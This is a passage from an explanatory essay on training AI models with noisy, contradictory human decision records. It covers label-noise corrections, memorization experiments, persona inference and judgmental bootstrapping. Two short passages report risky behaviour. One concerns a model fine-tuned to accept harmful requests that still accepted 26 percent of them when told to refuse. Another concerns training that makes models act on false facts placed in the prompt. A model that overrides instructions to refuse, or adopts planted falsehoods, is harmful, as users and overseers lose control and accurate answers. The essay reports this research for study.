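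Natarajan and colleagues offer two corrections for a developer who knows the error rates. The simpler one moves the cutoff on the model's output to $(1-\rho_++\rho_-)/2$, which is 35 percent in this example, or achieves the same during training by giving recorded approvals a weight of 0.65 and recorded refusals a weight of 0.35. The other one changes the penalty so that the errors cancel on average. Write $\ell_A$ for the usual penalty when the label is approval and $\ell_R$ for the penalty when it is refusal. In this office, a recorded refusal keeps its usual penalty, and a recorded approval gets

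$$\frac{\ell_A - 0.3\,\ell_R}{0.7}$$

A claim that deserves approval has a 70 percent chance of the second penalty and a 30 percent chance of the first. These average to $\ell_A$, the penalty it would have had with a correct label. With such corrections, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88 percent accuracy on an artificial dataset after corrupting 40 percent of the labels.

In practice, the error rates are hard to find. Natarajan and colleagues tune them by trying different values and checking the results on held-back data. An organization would do better to have a few hundred old cases carefully decided again, because agreement with held-back data is a poor test if that data contains the same errors.

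### Noise or another rule?

These corrections assume that the error rate is the same for all cases with the same correct decision. But officials usually disagree about particular kinds of case, so the error rate depends on the facts, and the share of approvals on file is much weaker evidence of the correct decision.

Suppose an office's files show that it approved 70 percent of a certain type of claim. Approval may have been right for every claim, and officials decided the other 30 percent wrongly. Or the claims may differ in a way that officials could see but the files omit, so that every decision was right. The files would be the same in either case, but a developer should correct the decisions only in the first.

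Repeated decisions on the same claims would distinguish the two offices. If three officials decided each claim independently, all three would agree on 37 percent of the claims in the first office (0.7³ + 0.3³) and on every claim in the second. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that with $C$ possible decisions a developer generally needs at least $2C-1$ independent labels per case. A yes-or-no decision requires three because there are three unknown numbers: the share of cases that deserve approval, and the approval rates for deserving and undeserving cases. Each additional label per case provides one more independent figure from which to estimate them. The NeurIPS experiments had two committees per paper, so they provide one label too few.

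Organizations rarely decide a case three times, so Nguyen and colleagues generate the missing labels from similar cases. This works well on photographs, where two similar pictures usually show the same kind of object. It does not help in the claims office, where all claims of one type look identical on file and labels taken from other claims only reproduce the split between Ana and Ben.

The claims office is an extreme case of the problem. The error rate is 1/2 for mixed claims and 1/6 for the others, whether one takes Ana's rule or Ben's as correct. The rules "either merit is enough" and "both merits are necessary" therefore fit equally well.

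Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, calculate how much error is unavoidable in such situations. They define the signal strength of a yes-or-no case as

$$\frac{\tilde\eta-\tfrac12}{\eta-\tfrac12}$$

or zero if this is negative. Where the strength is zero, no method that sees only the noisy files can guarantee doing better than guessing. If Ana's rule is correct, the strength is 2/3 for clear-cut claims and zero for mixed ones. Mixed claims are half of the total, so no method can guarantee an error rate below a quarter.

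Zhu and colleagues also prove that the simplest approach, training as if every label were correct, comes close to the best possible guarantee. They achieved leading results on a set of photographs with imperfect human labels by training a simple classifier this way on features that a network had learned without labels. The theorem is good news for developers who lack the resources for elaborate corrections. But it compares methods by their worst case and assumes no outside information, so a developer who knows who decided each case, or which rule ought to apply, may be able to do much better.

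### Decisions by pure chance

If Cal decided every claim, the facts of a claim would not help predict its decision. In Menon and colleagues' formula, this happens when $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ add to 1, because $\eta$ then drops out of the equation. The model can then learn only the base rate, the overall share of each decision.

The outcomes also depend on how the developer turns the model's probabilities into decisions. Suppose an office approves 30 percent of applications by lottery. A model trained on its files gives every applicant a 30 percent probability of approval. Sampling from that probability continues the lottery, but always choosing the most likely answer refuses everyone, because each applicant has a 70 percent probability of refusal.

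A network trained on random labels can still learn something about the cases themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes experiments in which training on randomly labeled pictures sometimes sped up later training on new pictures with real labels, and sometimes hurt it. These effects concern the network's general knowledge of its inputs, which doesn't help it predict the next random label.

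### Memorizing individual files

The calculation so far assumed that many files have identical facts. Real files contain names, dates, claim numbers and free text, so hardly any two are the same. For a unique file, the share of approvals among identical files is either 0 or 1. A model with enough parameters can reduce its penalty almost to zero by memorizing the label of each training case.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned to reproduce all the random labels of its training pictures, but it scored 9.8 percent on new pictures, about the same as guessing. With the real labels, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, and it scored 86 percent on new pictures.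 On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95 percent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was puzzling. Statisticians had assumed that models predict new cases well if they are too simple to fit noise. Such a model would have visibly failed to fit random labels during training. These networks could fit anything, yet they still found the real pattern when there was one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the now standard conclusion that a network's capacity alone cannot explain how well it generalizes.

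Part of the explanation is the order in which networks learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which suggests that it quickly picked up patterns that many examples share. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize exceptions later. They also found that some standard techniques, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, hinder memorization with little harm to real learning.

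Developers use this order to clean their data, either by stopping training early or by treating cases that still have a high penalty early in training as mislabeled. But an unusual case with a correct label also has a high penalty at that stage. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this kind of filter can discard difficult but especially informative examples near the boundary between two labels. The filter would probably have removed many of the unexplained bail decisions in Harris County.

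### When memorization does harm

Memorization is harmful when a stored exception affects the model's answers on other cases. A model of the claims office might decide each new claim by copying the most similar old file. The office approved five in six of the old claims that were documented and on time, so the model would approve five in six new claims of that type and refuse the rest. It would reproduce the office's arbitrary differences between similar claims, even though its developer never asked for sampling. Across all types of claim, its answers would match the office's next decisions 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a model that learned the approval rate for each type and always gave the most likely answer.

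The exception does little damage if the model ties it to details that new cases don't share, such as a claim number. Arpit and colleagues suspected that large networks do something like this. When they mixed meaningless pictures into a set of handwritten digits, larger networks did better on clean test data, perhaps because they had room to store the meaningless pictures without disturbing what they had learned about digits. But they found no relationship between network size and accuracy with random labels on CIFAR10.

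*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of small language models to see how this works. The researchers trained a model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had a wrong answer. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct answer to almost all of the mislabeled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After about 5,000 steps it began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still solving new sums almost perfectly.

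The model kept its arithmetic when it memorized the wrong answers. Du and colleagues decoded its intermediate calculations for the mislabeled sums and found the correct first digit in the second-to-last layer about half the time. The memorized digit replaced it only in the last layer. In a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", they erased the model's intermediate result, the mentor's identity. This also damaged its recall of memorized wrong answers, so memorization seems to rely on the same steps as reasoning.

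That is reassuring for an organization with one clear rule and a few errors. Du and colleagues tested error rates of only 2 to 10 percent, and they expect generalization to collapse at much higher rates. They also note that in some settings networks memorize first and learn the general rule much later. In the claims office, a model has no single rule to apply to mixed claims when memorization fails.

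Otherwise harmless memorization can still make the model's probabilities unreliable. A model that has stored thousands of individual decisions may become very confident in general. If it assigns 99 percent probability to one answer on new mixed claims, it will be wrong half the time, and its average penalty will be 3.3 bits instead of the 1 bit it would get by assigning 50 percent. If a manager sends a human only the cases where the model is uncertain, no human will review these claims. Outsiders may also be able to exploit memorized exceptions.

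### How much data heavy noise requires

Neural networks can tolerate a large amount of random error in their labels if they have enough data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labeled copies for every correctly labeled picture of a handwritten digit. Only about 11 percent of the labels were then correct, compared with 10 percent if all the labels had been random, yet the best network classified 91 percent of new digits correctly. For everyday photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85 percent accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

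Rolnick and colleagues also made one wrong label more common than the others. The networks still performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than that wrong one, but failed as the two became equally common. The claims office approves and refuses mixed claims exactly equally often, so even unlimited data would not help.

The amount of data needed grows quickly as the margin shrinks. Detecting a difference half as large typically takes four times as many observations, and the digit experiments follow this pattern fairly well. To reach 90 percent accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, or 22,000 labels in total. With 50 random labels for each correct one, it needed about 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in total. The margin shrank by a factor of 4.6 and the total grew by a factor of 23, close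 to the expected 21 (4.6 squared).

For yes-or-no decisions with symmetric errors, the margin is proportional to $1-2\tau$, where $\tau$ is the error rate. An error rate of 20 percent therefore requires about 3 times as much data as clean labels, 30 percent about 6 times, and 40 percent 25 times. In theory, an error rate below 50 percent leaves the most likely answer unchanged, but a developer with a fixed number of files may not have enough data to find it.

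### Language models trained on wrong labels

Tests on pretrained language models are consistent with this. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models were fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) on customer reviews labeled positive or negative, after some of the labels had been flipped. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each model classified correctly.

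| Model | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Accuracy fell by less than 4 points when 20 percent of the labels were wrong, and by 9 to 37 points when 40 percent were wrong. At 40 percent, Qwen2 did not do much better than chance. Spelling and grammar errors in the reviews had almost no effect. Individual figures deserve some caution, since Llama-2 did better with 30 percent of labels flipped than with none, and on a question-answering task it did much worse at 30 percent than at 40.

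The largest model did best at 40 percent, but that isn't clear evidence that size protects against noise. Qwen2 is four times as large as GPT-2 and did worse. The training methods also differed. Training could change every parameter of GPT-2, but only a small set of added parameters in the two larger models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reviews earlier work which found that the second method resists label noise better, probably because it leaves less room for memorization. All three models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model may already be able to recognize a positive review and need few labels to learn what the developer wants, but it can learn an organization's private rules only from the files.

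Randomly flipped labels are also easier for a model to handle than the errors in most organizations' records. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study in which BERT, a small language model from Google, withstood random flips but did substantially worse when the errors depended on the content of the text. The errors in an organization's records are closer to the second type, because its officials disagree mainly about particular kinds of case.

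## What language models learn from contradictory text

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on text that contradicts itself. The models in the flipped-label experiment, by contrast, had already learned language before they were shown any wrong labels. Krestnikov's main corpus contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. Right and wrong solutions are therefore equally common, and the problem doesn't indicate which kind will follow.

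Krestnikov wanted to know whether training would favor correct solutions even though they were no more frequent than wrong ones. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. A step that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11, and the next problem goes wrong in some unrelated way. In another, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, such as multiplying out a(b + c) as ab + c.

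### Adding up the wrong answers

Researchers usually test this by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution, but this is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose a problem has ten plausible wrong solutions, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one 5 percent. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any wrong one, although the wrong solutions together are just as probable as the correct one.

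Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and adds up their probabilities:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

In the example this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 percent, which is correct for a model with no preference. The table shows how the two measures, in percent, differ on the same models.

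| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons won by the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | One false rule: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

Even the smallest model seems to favor correct solutions in single comparisons. When the probabilities are summed, a preference appears only at 86 million parameters, where correct solutions receive 59.0 percent of the total. Counting only the one error that the corpus contains would have raised that share to 77.6 percent and tripled its apparent margin over 50 percent.

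Small models spread probability over solutions they never saw, so their very low shares don't mean that they favored errors. On a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave wrong answers more than a third of the probability even after training on an error-free corpus. This spread could hide a weak preference for the truth. On a second corpus, where each problem has either a correct or a wrong solution, the share was already 57.6 percent at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4 percent at 86 million.

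Against one consistent false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. The shares of 43.5 to 48.8 percent are slightly below half mainly because the wrong solutions are a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7 to 49.3 percent. What counted was how common the false rule was. When 60 percent of solutions followed it, the smallest model favored the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent. (Single comparisons are fair here, because the rule allows only one wrong solution per problem.)

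### What Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the work made the bolder argument that, because training a language model resembles compressing its corpus, training should favor the simpler truth over a complicated system of errors, and favor it more as the errors get more complicated. Krestnikov tested this by adding more false rules and choosing one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success rate in single comparisons from 47 to 79 percent. But its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, so the whole gain came from dividing the errors into more kinds.

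A second experiment used a single false rule for multiplication that adds an error from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Krestnikov again found that the preference seemed to grow with complexity when counting only the error in the corpus, but that the growth disappeared when adding up all the possible errors.

Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that more complicated errors lose more, that models of every size favor the truth, and that consistent errors do better than the truth.

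The second experiment also produced an exception. With only one number in the table, the false rule is perfectly consistent, yet the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 55.6 percent of the probability, and the model with 3.5 million gave it 62.6 percent. This rule makes only the first multiplication in a solution wrong. The correct steps that follow may make the models less likely to favor the rule, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

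### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment tested whether it matters that a model can predict the error. It used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and scored them on new problems. The scoring used the same set of possible wrong answers, about 17 or 18 per problem, for every corpus except the one with a single consistent false rule. In one corpus, the program drew the wrong answer at random from that set. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, so a model could learn the pattern.

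| Wrong answers in the training corpus | Share of the correct answer across model sizes |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4–99.0% |
| Drawn at random | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Predictable from a digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The truth thus still had a modest advantage over random errors in models about 35 times as large as the biggest in the first experiment, but the advantage vanished when the errors were predictable. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than the wrong answer that fit the pattern, so the last row doesn't show that the models came to prefer the errors. The low share may partly reflect weaker arithmetic.

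These results suggest that training may partly cancel out scattered mistakes in company records, but not a consistent bad practice. If half of a refund desk's replies follow the manual and the rest are wrong in unrelated ways, the model should give the manual's answer somewhat more than half of the probability. If the rest all apply the same unlawful deduction, the model will probably learn the deduction as thoroughly as the manual's answer. This is an inference from arithmetic corpora and small models. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and a refund policy has nothing like the laws of algebra, which connect each correct solution to all the others.

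Whether a model can recover the correct decision also depends on the kind of decision. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so its errors can't be spread across many values the way errors in refund amounts can. At a 50 percent error rate, the right and wrong answers are equally common, and a model can't tell from the records which is right.

Dividing the errors among different wrong answers has a practical benefit, though this doesn't show whether models prefer truth. When a model outputs its most likely answer, the correct answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong answer. With this method, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 percent of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5 percent after training on the false rule.

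### Inferring the author

Real archives usually contain clues about which kind of answer will follow, such as an email's signature, its tone or earlier decisions by the same person. Since these clues help with prediction, training rewards a model for inferring something about the author.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them without recording who wrote each one.

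The trained model's articles contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's do, but most were internally consistent. Thirty-one percent fitted the first type of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the authors who believe everything. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average state for the first type of author, it generated that author's statements 89 percent of the time.

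Andreas concludes that such a model, as a whole, does not in any sense believe any of the statements, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

The claims office shows how quickly a few clues can identify an official. An ideal predictor weighs each official's rule by the probability that this official is writing:

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{file}) = \sum_{\text{officials}} P(\text{official} \mid \text{file}) \times P(\text{approve} \mid \text{official, claim})$$

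Without clues, the probability that a documented but late claim succeeds is 50 percent. Suppose the file also contains an earlier decision in which the same unnamed official approved a claim of this type. Ana always approves such claims, Cal approves half of them, and Ben approves none, so the official is Ana with probability 2/3 and Cal with probability 1/3. The probability of another approval rises to 5/6. It is 90 percent after two such approvals and 98.5 percent after five. If the single earlier decision had been a refusal, the probability of approval would have been 1/6.

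With enough context, then, the model continues in the manner of Ana or Ben instead of applying the pooled rule that gives equal weight to documents and punctuality. How closely a real model approaches this ideal depends on its training, but the same kind of inference occurs with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favorable, and it predicted the sign of the rating with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write favorable or unfavorable reviews.

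### Reliable and unreliable authors

A model may also group authors. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that reliable sources resemble one another, for example in style, and that a model learns to recognize the group. They use "persona" to mean the features that such a group shares.

Joshi and colleagues' evidence comes partly from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with misconceptions. Before Alpaca began to answer, a classifier reading its internal state could predict better than chance whether the answer would be true. The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. On the other questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the proportion of true answers rose from 39 to 74 percent according to an automated judge, and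 from 32 to 58 percent according to human judges. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not produce a similar gain.

The fine-tuning could hardly have taught the model the missing facts. Joshi and colleagues think it made the model answer as a reliable author would. They acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to answer "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false premise.

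To control what the models had seen, they also trained small transformers on equations by invented authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one corpus, reliable authors used the true meaning of almost every operator, and unreliable authors almost never did. When tested on operators that an author had not used in training, the models continued with the true meaning for reliable authors and the false meaning for unreliable ones.

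In another corpus, each author was right about different operators, so there was no reliable group. The model's guesses followed no clear pattern, and it gave the false meaning for the most reliable of the tested authors. An organization's records may resemble this corpus. If one employee is careful about refunds but careless about baggage claims, and a colleague is the opposite, a model has no general type of careful employee to learn.

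Classifiers could recover the true result from the model's internal state just before it answered in more than 90 percent of cases, and the false result in 79 to 96 percent, regardless of which kind of author the equation named. The model seems to compute both answers and then select the one that fits the author.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, found something similar in four larger language models. They trained the models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the person's university. Through most of its layers, a model trained on contradictory biographies became as confident of its answer as one trained on a single version, and it became uncertain only in the last few layers. They found no component that settles conflicts in general, and suggest that separate circuits may store the competing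 facts.

### Learning which sources to trust

The author matters when a model produces text, and the source of a document can also affect how much the model learns from it.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions stating whom an alias stands for, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition began with one of two random strings, the first if it agreed with the questions and answers and the second if it did not.

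The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, all of them correct, with no accompanying questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about a new alias better if the reliable string had preceded its definition, because the string had led it to learn more from that definition.

The difference was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. It grew with the string's reliability. When the reliable string was right 95 percent of the time, its false definitions influenced the model more than true definitions from the unreliable source. A model trained on an archive might likewise give more weight to a mistaken memo under a trusted letterhead than to a correct message from someone who is usually wrong. But the evidence comes from artificial data, and one result remains unexplained. On a more direct test, the model did better with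 definitions that carried a new string than with those that carried the reliable one.

Models have similar tendencies from their earlier training. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 on contradictory biographies of invented people. When a newspaper-style text and a novel-style text disagreed, the model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version in 64 percent of tests. It favored correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones in 60 percent.

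Li and colleagues trace these habits to agreement with other texts. They invented two groups of newspapers and made one group agree with most of the other documents. The model then favored that group on new facts too. The same method could erase the model's preference for newspaper style over novels, or reverse it by making the novels agree with the majority.

This could matter a great deal for company archives, where official policy is usually in polished documents and actual practice is in hasty chat messages. A model may at first give the policy more weight. If the decisions on file mostly match the chats, further training could teach it to give the chats more weight instead.

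### How the prompt selects a practice

A model trained on a whole archive can therefore learn many office practices. Training doesn't push it toward a single practice, because it is penalized for predicting either Ana's or Ben's letters badly. Which practice it follows depends on the prompt, the text it is given to continue. A name, date, letterhead or earlier decision in the prompt can make one practice more probable.

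If the prompt contains no such clue, sampling can supply one by chance. Andreas points out that a language model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs, and that each sampled word narrows down the possible authors. A reply that happens to open in Ana's brisk tone is then more likely to end with Ana's decision, so identical claims can get different answers if the sampled greetings differ.

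Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, deliberately trained this dependence on the prompt. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of invented facts, placing before each document the fact it takes for granted. Then they put new false facts in the prompt. When answering simple questions, the model acted on these facts without attributing them to the prompt 9 percent of the time before the training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The effect was weaker when users challenged the answers.

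Prompts can also contain conflicting documents, for instance when a company's system looks up old memos before it answers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on such conflicts. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. A model may therefore favor a bad practice that appears in five retrieved emails over a policy that appears once.

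A prompt only partly controls learned behavior, because some of that behavior spreads to prompts that weren't used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models to each show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins in every answer. Each model learned its behavior under one fixed system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Behavior learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behavior learned under prompts that moved the model further from its default character tended to stay with those prompts. The correlation between distance from the default character and how narrowly the behavior spread was 0.72 for one family of models and 0.59 for the other.

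The default character matters because companies usually deploy language models as assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes assistant training as bringing out and refining one of the many characters a model has learned to simulate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that this character may be a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants can also take on traits of human characters from stories used in fine-tuning. Employees' emails might have a similar effect.

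If a developer trains an assistant on an archive under a generic prompt, the practices recorded there may become the assistant's defaults, and a later instruction to follow the manual may not fully override them. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a model trained without a system prompt to accept harmful requests still accepted 26 percent of them when instructed to refuse, up from none before that training.

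## When a model of inconsistent judges outperforms them

A model trained on people's inconsistent decisions can decide better than those people did. Bowman (1963) proposed this for production and employment scheduling in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*. He took the numbers in a scheduling rule from managers' past decisions, whereas an analyst would normally derive the rule from a model of the factory's costs. He then proposed using the rule to improve the managers' later decisions.

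### Right on average, erratic from day to day

Bowman thought that experienced managers give each consideration about the right weight on average, but that moods and irrelevant events push individual decisions off course. A rule built from their average weights would keep what they know and leave out the swings. Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, writes out the cost argument. Suppose that cost rises with the square of the distance between a decision and the best possible one. If a manager's decisions miss the best one by $A$ on average, and scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average extra cost is proportional to

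$$A^2 + \sigma^2$$

If loss is the square of the error, a manager who hires 10 workers too many on average, with a standard deviation of 30, loses an average of 100 units to bias and 900 to scatter. A rule that always makes the manager's average decision eliminates the loss from scatter but not the loss from bias.

Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, tested the idea at an electronics firm and found that the result depended on what the manager knew. The average rule did considerably better than the manager's initial production plans, which were based on little information about future sales. But the manager's revised plans, which used reliable information about particular items, were clearly better than the rule's. Someone who saw only that the revisions departed from the rule could easily have mistaken them for noise.

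Remus used a business game in which teams of undergraduates ran competing firms for eight rounds. Lower-ranked teams made more erratic decisions, as Bowman would have expected, but their decisions were also more biased. *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment*, a 1978 article on the same game, reports that both erraticness and bias varied linearly with a team's rank. *Information and Decision Systems for Production Planning* describes a scheduling experiment that supported Bowman's hypotheses. The students were beginners whose bias shrank as they played, whereas Bowman's theory concerns experienced managers. Still, a rule fitted to a low-ranked team's decisions would make them consistent but keep their bias.

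### The lens model equation

Psychologists studied the same effect in clinical judgment. In a method called judgmental bootstrapping, they fit a formula to a judge's past decisions and use it in the judge's place. They use the 1964 lens model equation to work out when this helps. The equation resembles the formula for agreement between two judges, with the correct answer in place of the second judge.

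Let $Y_e$ be the correct answer for a case, such as a later diagnosis, and $Y_s$ the judge's answer, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Fit a linear formula, a weighted sum of the facts on file, to each of them:

$$Y_e = \hat Y_e + u_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \hat Y_s + u_s$$

The hats mark the part that the formula predicts, and $u$ is what it misses. Four correlations then describe the situation:

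- $R_e$, between $Y_e$ and $\hat Y_e$, measures how well a linear formula can predict the correct answer.
- $R_s$, between $Y_s$ and $\hat Y_s$, measures how well a linear formula can predict the judge.
- $G$, between $\hat Y_e$ and $\hat Y_s$, measures how close the judge's weights come to the right ones.
- $C$, between $u_e$ and $u_s$, measures what the judge gets right that the formulas miss.

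The predicted parts have standard deviations $R_e$ and $R_s$, and the missed parts have $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. Least-squares fitting makes the missed parts uncorrelated with every fact on file, and therefore with both predicted parts. Only two terms remain in the correlation between the judge's answers and the correct ones:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

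The model of the judge answers with $\hat Y_s$ alone. This removes the second term, and it also removes $R_s$ from the first, because the model applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency:

$$r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition that Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, derived for the model to beat the judge:

$$G R_e (1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

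The left side is what the judge loses by applying the weights unevenly. The right side is what the judge gains from valid knowledge that a weighted sum of the recorded facts can't express, such as an informative combination of two facts or something noticed in an interview. At Kunreuther's electronics firm, the left side was larger when the manager made the first plans, and the right side was larger when the manager revised them.

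### Twenty-nine clinicians

Goldberg tested the condition on 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had taken a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used only these scores to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

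| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The typical clinician had $G = 0.68$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$, and $R_e$ was 0.46. The left side of the condition is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.072, and the right side is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.045. The model should therefore be more accurate by about 0.03, and it was. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they came from. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

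Modeling did not improve the panel's average rating. Averaging had already canceled most of the individual errors and raised $R_s$ to 0.89, so more consistency could add little. The average also preserved whatever valid knowledge the clinicians shared that a weighted sum could not capture, and $C$ rose to 0.13. The left side of the condition fell to 0.036 and the right side rose to 0.053, so the model performed slightly worse than the average rating.

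An organization's archive usually has one decision per case, so there is no panel average. But if cases reached the judges at random, a linear formula fitted to all their decisions together will have roughly the same weights as one fitted to the panel's average. In Goldberg's data that formula scored 0.33, worse than the full panel but better than the typical clinician, and it needs only one clinician per case. Imitating the best clinician would have been better still, but Goldberg found no way to identify that clinician without the diagnoses. A clinician's consistency was unrelated to their accuracy.

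### Random weights

Goldberg argued that the formula beats the judge because it extracts a sound policy from the judge's variable behavior. Dawes (1979) pointed out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that beating the judge doesn't establish this, because any formula is perfectly consistent, even one whose weights have nothing to do with the judge. If judges' weights reflect real expertise, a model of the judge should also beat a formula with random weights.

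Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan made that comparison. They put the facts on a common scale and set the direction of each weight in advance, so that higher grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favor. Then they drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each of five studies. They also tried weighting every fact equally. The table shows the average correlation with the correct answer.

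| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
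| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

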